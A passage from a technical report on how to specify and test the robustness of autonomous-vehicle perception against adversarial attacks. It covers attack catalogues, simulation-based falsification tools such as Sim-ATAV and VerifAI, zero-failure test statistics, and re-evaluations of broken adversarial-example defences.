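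Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the input, and arrive at eight. Most of these, such as stealing the network or inferring what was in its training data, need no road at all. A stickered stop sign falls into a very different category in each list:

| List | Entries | Entry for a stickered stop sign | Also in that entry |
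|---|---|---|---|
| Dede and colleagues | 5 scenarios | Altered signs and markings | Projected light, false lane markings |
| Monteuuis and colleagues | 4 profiles with subtypes | "Ground Truth Falsifier" | Signs that someone has removed |
| Shen and colleagues | 11 attack vectors | "Object texture" | Camouflaged cars, patterned clothes |
| Gupta and Passerone | 8 attack vectors | "Evasion" | False lidar points, phantom images on screens |

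A component could thus pass a test for "evasion" with one sticker and remain defenceless against every false lidar point.

### What the literature leaves out

Attack catalogues draw on published experiments, so gaps in the experiments carry over to the catalogues. Shen and colleagues analysed 53 papers published since 2017, of which 48 present new attacks and 8 present defences. More than 86 percent of the work concerns perception. Only 16 of the 63 attacks and defences in their tables (25 percent) were tested on a whole driving system, in simulation or with a real car. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7 percent. In research on drones, every attack paper included such a test.

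They name six gaps. The lack of whole-system tests is the most serious for a catalogue, followed by the lack of published code. Source code had been released for 7 of 34 papers from security conferences, so a tester would have to rebuild most attacks from their descriptions. The other four gaps are the small number of defences and the neglect of attacks through the car's networks, attacks on prediction and planning, and attacks on privacy or availability.

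In *SoK*, a later survey of the same type, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) found 20 attack methods in 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. They still list limited real-world testing and short evaluation periods as gaps. Most of the studies attack a single sensor, although many cars combine several. To show what single-sensor studies miss, Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false lidar points. It produced phantom objects that a defence monitoring one sensor would not detect.

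Gupta and Passerone propose shared datasets, metrics and evaluation protocols as future research. As of 2026, then, the field has many attack catalogues but no agreed way to run their entries as tests.

### Lists for approval

The French project PRISSMA, which ran from April 2021 to April 2024, came closer to a catalogue that an approval authority could use. It developed ways to test and certify automated transport systems that contain AI. One of its work packages set out to define how to validate the security of these systems. The researchers first surveyed known threats and selected those relevant to the project. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues then used the survey to define threats to be mitigated and security requirements in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. This order suits a catalogue because each requirement can be traced to a threat.

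The PRISSMA report on tests and audits includes a proposed validation protocol and a chapter on metrics, which covers robustness under uncertainty, inputs unlike the training data, active learning and calibration. These topics concern unfamiliar situations more than deliberate attacks. A detector that is well calibrated in unusual weather can still give a confident wrong answer when shown a sticker optimised to fool it.

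France presented PRISSMA to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles in autumn 2021, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists a document from France on the January 2025 agenda, GRVA-21-56, "Evaluate and certify automated and autonomous transport systems incorporating artificial intelligence bricks", dated 23 January 2025. The title mentions neither PRISSMA nor attacks, so it does not establish that France has given the working party a catalogue of attacks.

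Lists of ordinary driving hazards are more developed than attack catalogues. ISO 34502 (2022), a framework for scenario-based tests of automated driving on motorways, has a group of scenarios for perception disturbances, such as rain or glare that degrades what the sensors receive. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because its scope excludes cybersecurity. Attacks were also not a main topic at the UN working party's scenario workshop in Paris in September 2025, which focused on safety after cars go on sale and on differences between countries in traffic rules and road infrastructure, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of the GRVA workshop on scenarios* (2025).

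A tester could still borrow the format. A scenario with glare already specifies a road, a speed and the behaviour of other traffic. The tester could turn it into an attack scenario by replacing the measured strength of the sun with the threat parameters of a lamp and letting the attacker choose the worst moment to use it. The attacker's control over timing is the main difference, because accidental glare rarely coincides with the frame where the tracker is about to drop a pedestrian.

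### Why use a list at all

A fixed list of attacks makes tests repeatable. If the entry for a sticker attack includes the print file and the sticker's exact position, two laboratories can test the same attack, whereas two teams that each search for attacks for 200 hours will probably find different ones.

The results are also comparable. Shen and colleagues point out that braking distances differ so much between roads that results from whole-system tests can be compared only if the tests use the same scenario and calculate the measure in the same way. If two suppliers test with different junctions, speeds and stickers, a buyer can't tell from their reports which product is better.

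A shared list of attacks also makes some testing more affordable. The same survey puts the price of a suitable test vehicle at about $250,000, before the cost of a track and staff, which is too much for most university groups. With the list and an open simulator, a small supplier can find obvious weaknesses without paying for any of these. Safety and security tests can also share equipment. *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology* (2022) describes such an approach for a driverless shuttle, using a digital copy of the vehicle, software simulation and a real test environment.

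These advantages make a list most useful for rejecting products. If a car drives through a junction because of a sticker design that researchers published in 2018, the customer has a good reason to refuse the car, and nobody needs to argue about whether the attack is realistic. A pass is much less useful, for three reasons.

Attack catalogues go out of date quickly. Of the 53 papers in the 2022 survey, 85 percent appeared after 2019, so a catalogue compiled at the end of 2019 would have drawn on about eight of them. New attacks can also depend on conditions missing from tests that once seemed thorough. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that make a network misread a sign only when headlights shine on them. The 45 set-ups in PASS include sunrise, noon and sunset but no night, so such a patch would look harmless in all of them.

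Developers can tune their products to an attack catalogue, as they can to any published limit. If a supplier trains a network on the ten sticker layouts in a catalogue, an eleventh may still fool it.

A catalogue also provides no reliable way to measure coverage. The lists above divide much the same field into 5, 8, 11 or 20 entries, so the meaning of "passes 90 percent of the catalogue" depends on how the entries are divided. Splitting an easy entry in two could raise a product's score. Attacks can also be combined. Twenty methods form 190 pairs, and the infrared and lidar attack shows that a pair can matter more than either method alone. Shahbeigi and colleagues could count the rows of their table of camera disturbances because they had fixed the states in advance, but an attacker can invent a new state.

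### Revision, secrecy and ranges

Regular revision would keep an attack catalogue current, but regulators work slowly. For the UN rules on automated driving systems, GlobalAutoRegs reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. That is quick for a regulation but too slow to keep up with new sticker designs. The regulation could set out the kinds of attack and the pass rule, with the individual layouts in an annex that a technical body revises every year.

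Revising a catalogue raises the question of whether to retest cars already on the road. Dede and colleagues recommend assessing the security of an AI component throughout its life instead of once during development. For a catalogue, this would mean testing existing models against each new edition. But the supplier needs a fixed edition during development, so the contract should state which edition decides acceptance and how soon failures against later editions must be fixed.

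Undisclosed variants, like the secret layouts suggested for the sticker limit, make it harder to tune a product to the test. But a supplier whose product fails will want to see the layout, and has a right to, since it can't check the verdict otherwise. Each layout therefore stays secret only until a product fails it. Two laboratories using different secret layouts may also reach different verdicts on the same product.

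Drawing the secret layouts from a published range reduces both problems. An entry could allow one or two stickers of up to a given area anywhere on the sign, at any speed between 15 and 50 km/h, and a computer would draw the variants at random. A supplier that trains for the entire range is doing what the customer wants. The testers deposit the random generator's seed with a third party before the test and publish it afterwards, so anyone can check that they did not pick layouts to suit a particular supplier.

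Ranges also keep a result from depending on which grid values were tested. ShapeShifter made the simulated car cross the line at 10 mph but not at 15. If Shen and colleagues had started their grid at 15 mph, they would have found no violation, and they can't tell from their five fixed speeds where between 10 and 15 mph the car stops crossing the line.

Like the sampling methods in the ISO/IEC draft, random draws can miss rare failures. If 3 percent of the variants in a range make the car fail, 100 draws include at least one about 95 percent of the time. If only one variant in a thousand makes it fail, 100 draws miss that variant about 90 percent of the time, and finding it takes an automated search within the range.

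Ranges are the most useful of the three remedies because they make revision and secrecy more effective. None of the three makes it possible to measure coverage as a percentage, so a passing result should be reported with the ranges and the catalogue edition instead.

### The requirement that the catalogue yields

Rewritten as a test, with invented figures, the sign scenario of Dede and colleagues becomes:

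1. Function and operating conditions: the car stops at a stop sign with its front before the line and brakes no harder than 5 m/s². It approaches on a straight, dry road at 15 to 50 km/h, in overcast daylight, low sun, or darkness with dipped headlights.
2. Attacker's means: the attacker puts one or two stickers of plain or reflective material anywhere on the face of one sign. Together they cover at most 624 square centimetres. He knows the network's weights and the tracker's settings.
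3. Measure: the number of approaches in which the car crosses the line, fails to stop or brakes too hard, counted separately for each variant. The testers also record the frames in which the detector misses the sign, which helps to explain failures and doesn't affect the verdict.
4. Threshold: no such approach in 60, for each variant driven on the track and for the unaltered sign.
5. Test procedure and effort: the testers draw 100 variants at random from the ranges, add the 20 layouts in the current edition of the catalogue, and run each of the 120 ten times in a simulator. They print the five that bring the car closest to failure and drive them on a closed track. With the unaltered sign, that makes 360 approaches, or 12 hours at two minutes each. Any variant that fails goes into the next edition.
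6. Exact system version tested: the complete vehicle, with version numbers for the camera, the network's weights, the tracker, the sensor fusion and the planner. The junction is missing from the car's digital map, since a car that knows the sign from its map could pass with a covered camera.

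## Searching simulated scenes for failures: Sim-ATAV and VerifAI

Random draws from a range of attacks can easily miss a rare failure, because each draw ignores the results of the others. Falsification instead uses an automated search to find a test case that violates a stated requirement. The software simulates a drive, scores how close the car came to failing, and uses the score to choose the next drive. Sim-ATAV and VerifAI are two toolkits that do this for vehicles with neural networks on board.

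### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

A pixel budget allows thousands of values to change, while a simulator has far fewer parameters to search, such as the position of a parked car, its colour, the time of day or the amount of rain. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) calls the space these parameters define a semantic feature space. Each point in it describes a complete scene, which the simulator turns into camera images, so if the search moves a car, its shadow moves too.

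They also test the perception component inside a complete simulated vehicle. It is easy to write a requirement that the car must not hit a traffic cone, even though nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are a cone. In their first example, a self-driving car has to change lanes to get round some cones and a broken-down car. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the self-driving car crashed. An attacker could set this up with an orange car and a few cones.

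### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

The search needs a requirement that a computer can evaluate. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, write theirs in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. One of their requirements is that a sensor detects a visible object within a set time. For a pedestrian and a limit of one second, it reads:

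$$\Box\big((W \wedge \neg D) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}(D \vee \neg W)\big)$$

$W$ means that the pedestrian is visible to the sensor, and $D$ means that the sensor detects him. The box means "at all times", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next second". So whenever the pedestrian is visible but undetected, the sensor must detect him within a second unless he goes out of sight first.

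The logic also gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if it violates it, and close to zero if the result was close. Suppose that $D$ means a confidence score of at least 0.5 and that the pedestrian stays in view throughout. The software finds the highest score in every one-second window, takes the lowest of these, and subtracts 0.5. If the lowest is 0.62, the run gets +0.12. If moving the parked car by 30 centimetres reduces it to 0.53, the run gets +0.03. Both runs pass, but the search can use the drop to choose which way to move the car next. It can't do this if the perception component outputs only "detected" or "not detected".

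A precise formula can still be too weak. A component that detects the pedestrian in one frame out of thirty satisfies this one, although a tracker that needs several frames in a row would never register him. A stricter version requires half a second of unbroken detection:

$$\Box\big(W \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,\Box_{[0,0.5]}(D \vee \neg W)\big)$$

### Sim-ATAV: 195 tests and a guided search

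Tuncali's group, from Arizona State University and Toyota, built Sim-ATAV around an open-source robot simulator. The simulated car has a camera, lidar and radar, and a neural network called SqueezeDet finds objects in the camera images. The researchers kept the car's planner and controller simple because they wanted to evaluate the testing method, not a product.

They wrote five requirements. Two apply to the whole car, which should not collide with anything (R1) and should not brake hard without need or too often (R5). Two apply to the perception component. A sensor should detect visible objects in time (R2), and the error in an object's estimated position should not stay large for too long (R3). R4 links the two levels by requiring that a collision not follow shortly after a sensor fault. A violation of R4 shows that the collision came soon after the fault, but not that the fault caused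 it.

In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car and crosses the road. The search can vary 13 parameters: the speed and lane position of the self-driving car, the pedestrian's walking speed, the model of the parked car, and the red, green and blue values of its paint and of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers. Even with five car models and only three values for each of the other parameters, there are 2.7 million combinations. At about 40 seconds a run, simulating them all would take more than three years.

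Tuncali and colleagues therefore started with a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three, at least once. Take a car that is white or blue, trousers that are white or blue, and light that is day or dusk. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | Car | Trousers | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
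| 1 | white | white | day |
| 2 | white | blue | dusk |
| 3 | blue | white | dusk |
| 4 | blue | blue | day |

A failure that needs a white car, white trousers and dusk together would still go undetected. Such combinations matter. With a white car and a pedestrian in white trousers, SqueezeDet found the pedestrian but missed the car, and with a different model of white car it did the reverse.

The real array had 195 tests. It covered every three-way combination of values among the two speeds, the lane position and the car model, and every pair of values among the remaining parameters. For each requirement, the researchers then used simulated annealing to search from the passing tests with the lowest robustness values. This method makes random changes, keeps those that lower the value, and sometimes keeps one that raises it to avoid getting stuck. Each search had 300 runs.

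| Requirement | Failures in the 195 tests | Further failures in 300 guided runs |
|---|---|---|
| R1, no collision | 67 | 5 |
| R2, timely detection | 65 | 8 |
| R4, no collision soon after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

Only a run with a collision can violate R4, so the equal counts for R1 and R4 mean that every collision in the array followed a period of poor detection. The guided search found one new collision per 60 runs, compared with one per three runs for the array. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, which started from tests that the car had passed. There are no results for 300 purely random runs, so it is unclear how much the guidance helped.

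Guidance seems more useful where failures are rare. In another scenario, the car turns left at a junction while an oncoming car runs a red light. Many collisions in this scenario are unavoidable, so the researchers searched for violations of R4 and found one after 58 runs. The perception system had misjudged the oncoming car's position, and the emergency braking started too late. In a scenario with two cars turning left, they searched for uncomfortable braking and found three brake releases in quick succession after 232 runs.

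### Scenic programs and the VerifAI sampler

VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, usually generates its scenes from programs in Scenic, a language that Fremont, Yue and colleagues designed for this purpose (*Scenic*, 2018). A Scenic program describes a family of scenes. For instance, the line `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side, and each run picks a position at random. A `require` statement rules out scenes that break a condition.

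Fremont and colleagues used simulated scenes to find out why a network had detected one car as three. They wrote programs that each generated 150 images, keeping most of the scene fixed and varying the rest. When only the car's model and colour changed, 80 percent of the network's detections were correct, compared with 51 percent when only the background changed, so the model and colour seemed to matter most. The same method could help to explain why a particular sticker fools a network.

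VerifAI simulates the scenes, scores them against the requirement, and stores the failures in a table. Its passive samplers ignore earlier results. Some draw at random, and one, the Halton sequence, spreads its points evenly over the ranges. Its active samplers use the scores to concentrate on regions where failures seem likely.

The most complete published case involves an aircraft. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) tests Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which steers a plane along a runway using a camera on the wing. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers let it start up to 8 metres away, so they relaxed the requirement to give it ten seconds to reach the line. They varied six parameters, two for the plane's position and one each for its heading, the clouds, the rain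 and the time of day.

In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 percent and left the runway in 9.1 percent. Plots of the stored results showed poor performance early in the morning, at a runway intersection, and on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected that the plane's shadow caused the afternoon failures, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. When they repeated the failing runs with the controller using the true position instead of the network's estimate, the plane met the requirement every time, so the network was responsible for all the failures. After retraining on an evenly spread set of scenes, TaxiNet met the requirement in 83 percent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 percent, but it still couldn't handle the intersection.

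Such percentages depend on how often the program samples each condition. If it had sampled more early mornings, the original 55.2 percent would have been lower. A requirement against attacks should therefore be based on the worst case found rather than the share of failing runs.

### Repeating the simulated cases on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked whether simulated failures also happen with a real car. They scanned part of a test site in Concord, California, and rebuilt it in a simulator. In the test scenario, a self-driving Lincoln running the open-source software Apollo turned right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far he walked before stopping, and how long he hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5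 metres apart, so the robustness value was the smallest distance between them minus 2.5 metres.

Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 percent were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy on a motor-driven platform:

| Result in the simulator | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
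| Safe, with safe tests all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated and track outcomes agreed in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe tests (62.5 percent) and 14 of 15 runs of the safe ones (93.3 percent). In one run the car hit the dummy. The agreement supports using simulation to decide what to drive on the track, although eight runs of two tests are too few for a reliable rate.

The robustness values transferred less well. In the test that was safe in the simulator but unsafe on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the dummy, farther than in one of the two "robustly safe" tests. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres. Another test gave distances between 3.4 and 14.4 metres in five track runs. A contract that relied on a simulated safety margin of a metre or two would therefore be unwise.

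To measure the gap between simulation and the track, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the actual timings. They compared the car's paths by their largest deviation in metres or seconds. Simulated paths differed from real ones by 5 to 11, and repeated simulations with identical settings differed from each other by 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

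A perception failure caused only one of the six unsafe track runs, the one with the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo's planning likely caused four others, and a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path caused the sixth. A test of the whole car can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the perception component, so a requirement for that component needs its own formula.

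*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulator, mixed reality and real driving. Only mixed reality, which combines physical and simulated elements, reproduced the failures from real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the gap between simulation and reality from variation between repeated runs of the same simulation. The distinction matters for a test report because repeated runs measure only that variation, and checking whether the simulation is wrong requires a comparison with real measurements.

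Recorded data allows an easier comparison for the perception component. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program to search for real, labelled images that match the simulated scene. If the network also fails on those images, the failure is probably not an artefact of the rendering. The method won't work for a newly designed sticker, because no recorded image contains it.

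### Attacks in the simulated scene

None of the searches so far included a printed attack pattern. A sticker's position, size and angle fit well into a semantic space, but its pattern doesn't, because even a coarse colour pattern of 20 by 20 squares has 1,200 values, far more than the 6 or 13 parameters above. The TaxiNet study originally included a tyre mark on the runway, but the researchers dropped it because its effect was negligible. Nobody had optimised the mark to fool the network, so the result is little evidence of how the network would respond to one that an attacker would paint.

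One solution is to have an attack algorithm design the pattern and then have the search vary the scene around it. AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang's tool for rebuilding real scenes from photographs, can be used for the search. It represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions and adds new blobs for the patch, which it ties to the object's surface so that the patch doesn't float in front of it. It also subtracts the failures that occur in the same views without the patch, which leaves those due to the attack.

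*R-PGA* (2026) designs camouflage for whole cars in similar reconstructed scenes, but it separates a surface's material from the light on it, so the software can change the lighting. While optimising the pattern, it applies falsification to its own attack, searching for the conditions in which the camouflage works worst and improving it there. In physical tests, the camouflage lowered detectors' average precision by 6.12 percent more than the best competing method. A tester who only tries patterns optimised for a single view will underestimate an attacker who uses this method.

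Other work puts attacks into simulations where the car reacts to what it sees. *AD²* (2026) ran three published attacks on camera perception against two networks that drive directly from sensor data. It scored driving by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, and it gives cost as the reason for not using a real vehicle. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) fed realistic generated images to two other driving networks, and both drove notably worse when surrounding cars behaved aggressively.

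Test results can change when the car is allowed to react. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving networks on adversarial scenes in which the recorded car does not react. This gave one of them, DiffusionDrive, the lowest collision rate in a test that replays such scenes. In a simulation where the car's decisions affect what happens next, its collision rate was 38.8 percent, slightly worse than the 37.5 percent before this training. A car could therefore do better on a requirement that specifies only replayed scenes without becoming safer.

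### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a search finds a scene in which the simulated component misses a visible pedestrian for more than a second, that one scene is enough to show that the requirement is false in that simulator. Anyone with the same software can check it, though repeated runs may differ. The track experiment shows that a failure found in simulation may or may not also happen on a road.

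A search that finds no failure shows only that this method found none from these starting points in this number of runs. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system always meets its requirement, so they look for violations instead. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions the term "semi-formal verification" for such methods, because the requirement is mathematical but the search is only a best effort.

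Whether Sim-ATAV finds a failure can depend on how many runs are allowed. Its search for uncomfortable braking succeeded on run 232, so with a limit of 200 runs the same car would have passed. Simulated annealing also involves chance, so a search with another random seed might have needed 100 runs or 500. A guided search does no better than a random one if the robustness value doesn't change as the search nears a failure. For example, a sticker might hide a sign only when it sits within one centimetre of a particular spot, and leave the confidence score normal everywhere else.

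### Ranges and budgets as contract terms

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) lists four levels at which engineers describe driving scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete one gives a single value. A requirement to be tested by falsification belongs at the logical level, and the choice of ranges can decide the result before any test begins.

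Parameter ranges that are too wide produce failures that nobody could prevent. Sim-ATAV's pedestrian scenario allows car speeds up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). At that speed, the car is 42 metres from the pedestrian when he is straight ahead, but needs 56 metres to stop even with very hard braking. Tuncali and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful adversary can always force a collision, so the requirement has to state when the car should be able to avoid one. The driver model in UN Regulation No. 157 could set that limit for the speed and timing of other road users.

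Ranges that are too narrow hide failures, and testers sometimes narrow them for practical reasons. In the track experiment, the researchers left out one group of unsafe tests because the equipment could hardly reproduce them. Yuan and Zhang base their larger study mainly on near and medium distances because their rendered scenes are less accurate farther away. A contract should list such gaps and require another test to cover them. Otherwise, a tester could avoid awkward conditions by choosing a simulator that can't show them.

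The budget should specify the number of runs, the search method, the starting points, the random seeds, and how many times a failure must recur to count when the simulator's results vary. The customer could also test the search by giving the testers a version of the network with a known weakness, such as missing pedestrians next to cars of a certain colour, without telling them what the weakness is. If the search can't find that weakness within the agreed budget, an unsuccessful search on the real product is very little evidence that the product has no such failures.

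### The requirement that a simulated search yields

With invented figures, a requirement for the pedestrian scenario could be:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component detects a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car within one second of his becoming visible, and without a break for at least half a second. The car drives at 20 to 50 km/h in daylight or dusk, with or without rain. The pedestrian walks at 1 to 2 m/s and wears clothes of any colour.
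2. Attacker's means: the attacker chooses the parked car's model, colour and position, and may stick one printed poster of up to 0.25 square metres (A2 size) anywhere on it. He knows the network's weights and designs the poster to work over the whole range of conditions.
3. Measure: the robustness value of the stricter formula above, computed from the detector's confidence scores. The worst run counts, and the testers don't average over runs.
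4. Threshold: no negative value in 20 track runs of any selected case. A component that meets the formula in only 90 percent of runs would pass a single case about 12 percent of the time. If a simulated failure doesn't recur on the track, the supplier has to explain the difference.
5. Test procedure and effort: the testers design ten posters. They simulate a covering array of 200 tests, then run 2,000 guided simulations from the 20 lowest passing values, which takes about 24 hours at 40 seconds a run. They repeat every failure ten times. The same search must first find a planted weakness in at least four of five attempts. The three worst cases and a scene without a poster go to the track, which makes 80 runs, or 13 to 20 hours at the 10 to 15 minutes a run that the California experiment needed.
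6. Exact system version tested: the camera, the image processing, the network's weights and the cut-off score, and also the simulator, its 3D models and its camera model, each with its version number. A change to the simulator requires a new search, even if the car's software stays the same.

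## Test mileage and broken defences: what statistics cannot show about attackers

Three of the requirements so far specify 60 approaches without a failure. The number comes from a standard rule for tests with no failures, which RAND, an American research institute, also used to estimate how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are safe. The rule works for ordinary driving but gives almost no assurance against someone who looks for failures on purpose, as a series of re-examined defences shows.

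### Trials without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ in every trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants confidence $C$ that the failure rate is below $p$ needs enough trials to push that probability down to $1-C$:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

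The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when the failure rate $p$ is small. At 95 percent confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/p$ trials. That is 60 trials for a failure rate of 5 percent (59 by the exact formula) and 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand.

The trials also have to be run in the conditions the claim covers. Sixty approaches on one cloudy afternoon provide very little evidence about performance in low sun.

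### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a trial. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe would take 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, roughly half a percent of the required distance.

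The 275 million miles assume that the cars cause no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement to 435 million miles. If the cars really are 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of proving it takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so an injury-free test takes only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million.

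They conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, and they recommend adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot projects. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that measuring the cars' safety accurately may be impossible until a great many of them are on the road. The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and RAND gave a figure of 1.12 for 2015 in testimony.

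Kalra and Paddock mention crashes from cyberattacks as a new risk, but their calculation can only count what happens to the test cars. Driving further makes the estimate for ordinary traffic more precise without helping to estimate the risk from attacks.

### The average scene and the worst one

Let $F(s)$ be 1 if the component fails in scene $s$ and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the mix of scenes that cars meet in ordinary traffic. Test-driving estimates the average

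$$p_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,[F(s)]$$

An attacker has a set $A$ of changes he can make, such as every sticker layout within an area limit, and he picks the one that works. The failure rate he can cause is

$$p_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{a\in A} F(a(s))\Big]$$

where $a(s)$ is the scene after the change. As long as he may also leave the scene alone, the second figure is at least as large as the first. Nothing limits the gap in the other direction. The average can be zero while the worst case is 100 percent, because a sticker that nobody has printed yet has never been on any road, and no mileage contains it.

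An attacker can exploit rare failures even in natural scenes. A network that fails in one natural scene in a million passes three million random tests with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000}$, or about 5 percent, so a tester who sees no failure can claim with about 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. An attacker with a copy of that network can also test random scenes, and at a thousand images a second he finds a failing one after 17 minutes on average. If he can rebuild that scene at a junction where 200 cars with this network pass every day, he causes 200 failures a day. If each car normally meets 1,000 scenes a day, it would take 200,000 cars to produce as many failures by chance.

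An attacker may not be able to recreate the conditions that cause a failure. If the failure needs a particular cloud behind a particular lorry, for example, the attacker can't reproduce it. This is why the threat parameters, which define $A$, matter so much.

Drawing test cases at random from $A$ instead of from ordinary traffic rarely helps. A sticker made of 20 by 20 black or white squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10¹²⁰. Even if 10⁷⁰ of them hid the sign, a random draw would hit one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. An attacker can follow the gradient instead, and in the toy network described earlier a single step was enough.

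### Thirteen defences and their own tests

Even careful researchers often misjudge their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented them all. Poor testing habits were only part of the reason, since nearly all defence papers included a test against an adaptive attacker by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017.

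Six of the thirteen, all tested on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, give an idea of the range:

| Defence | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks combined through an error-correcting code | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Network built to give attackers useless gradients, plus adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
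| Detector that checks how an image reacts to noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |
| Blending the input with other images | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| Detectors trained on adversarial examples | 55% accuracy | 37% |

The pixel budget was about 8/255, except for the networks trained to differ, where it was 0.01. Those networks are the most instructive case for anyone specifying a test effort. Their original evaluation used a ten-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. With 50 steps it was 20 percent, with 250 steps 10 percent, and with three random starts 7 percent. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5 percent, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

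More test images would not have revealed any of this. With 10,000 images, a result like 48.4 percent has a sampling error of about one percentage point. A tester could have used sound statistics to report "48.4 percent, plus or minus 1" and been wrong by 48 points.

The noise detector looked for images on which the network was unusually confident or unusually unstable, because existing attacks produced such images. Tramèr and colleagues built images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the detector flagged none of them.

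The last two defences in the table kept a good part of their accuracy, probably because both use adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images. But the blending added almost nothing, since the underlying network scored 42.5 percent without it. The trained detectors, which the re-examiners had at first expected to survive, did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

They conclude that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still weak. A contract requirement that names only "PGD with 100 steps" can therefore be met by a product that is still vulnerable to other attacks. They also argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the defence in question. AutoAttack, the best such tool at the time, had been tried on four of the same defences and only partly succeeded against two that their hand-designed attacks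 broke completely.

The group chose the thirteen defences for variety, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. Still, the inventors of twelve confirmed the results. None of the thirteen protected a car, as far as anyone knows, and most were tested against faint noise on tiny images. The finding that matters for automotive perception is about testing methods, which have a lot in common across applications.

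### Re-evaluations since 2025

That study is now six years old, and testing may have improved since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than a decade in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attackers break them. According to the same paper, adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on normal images.

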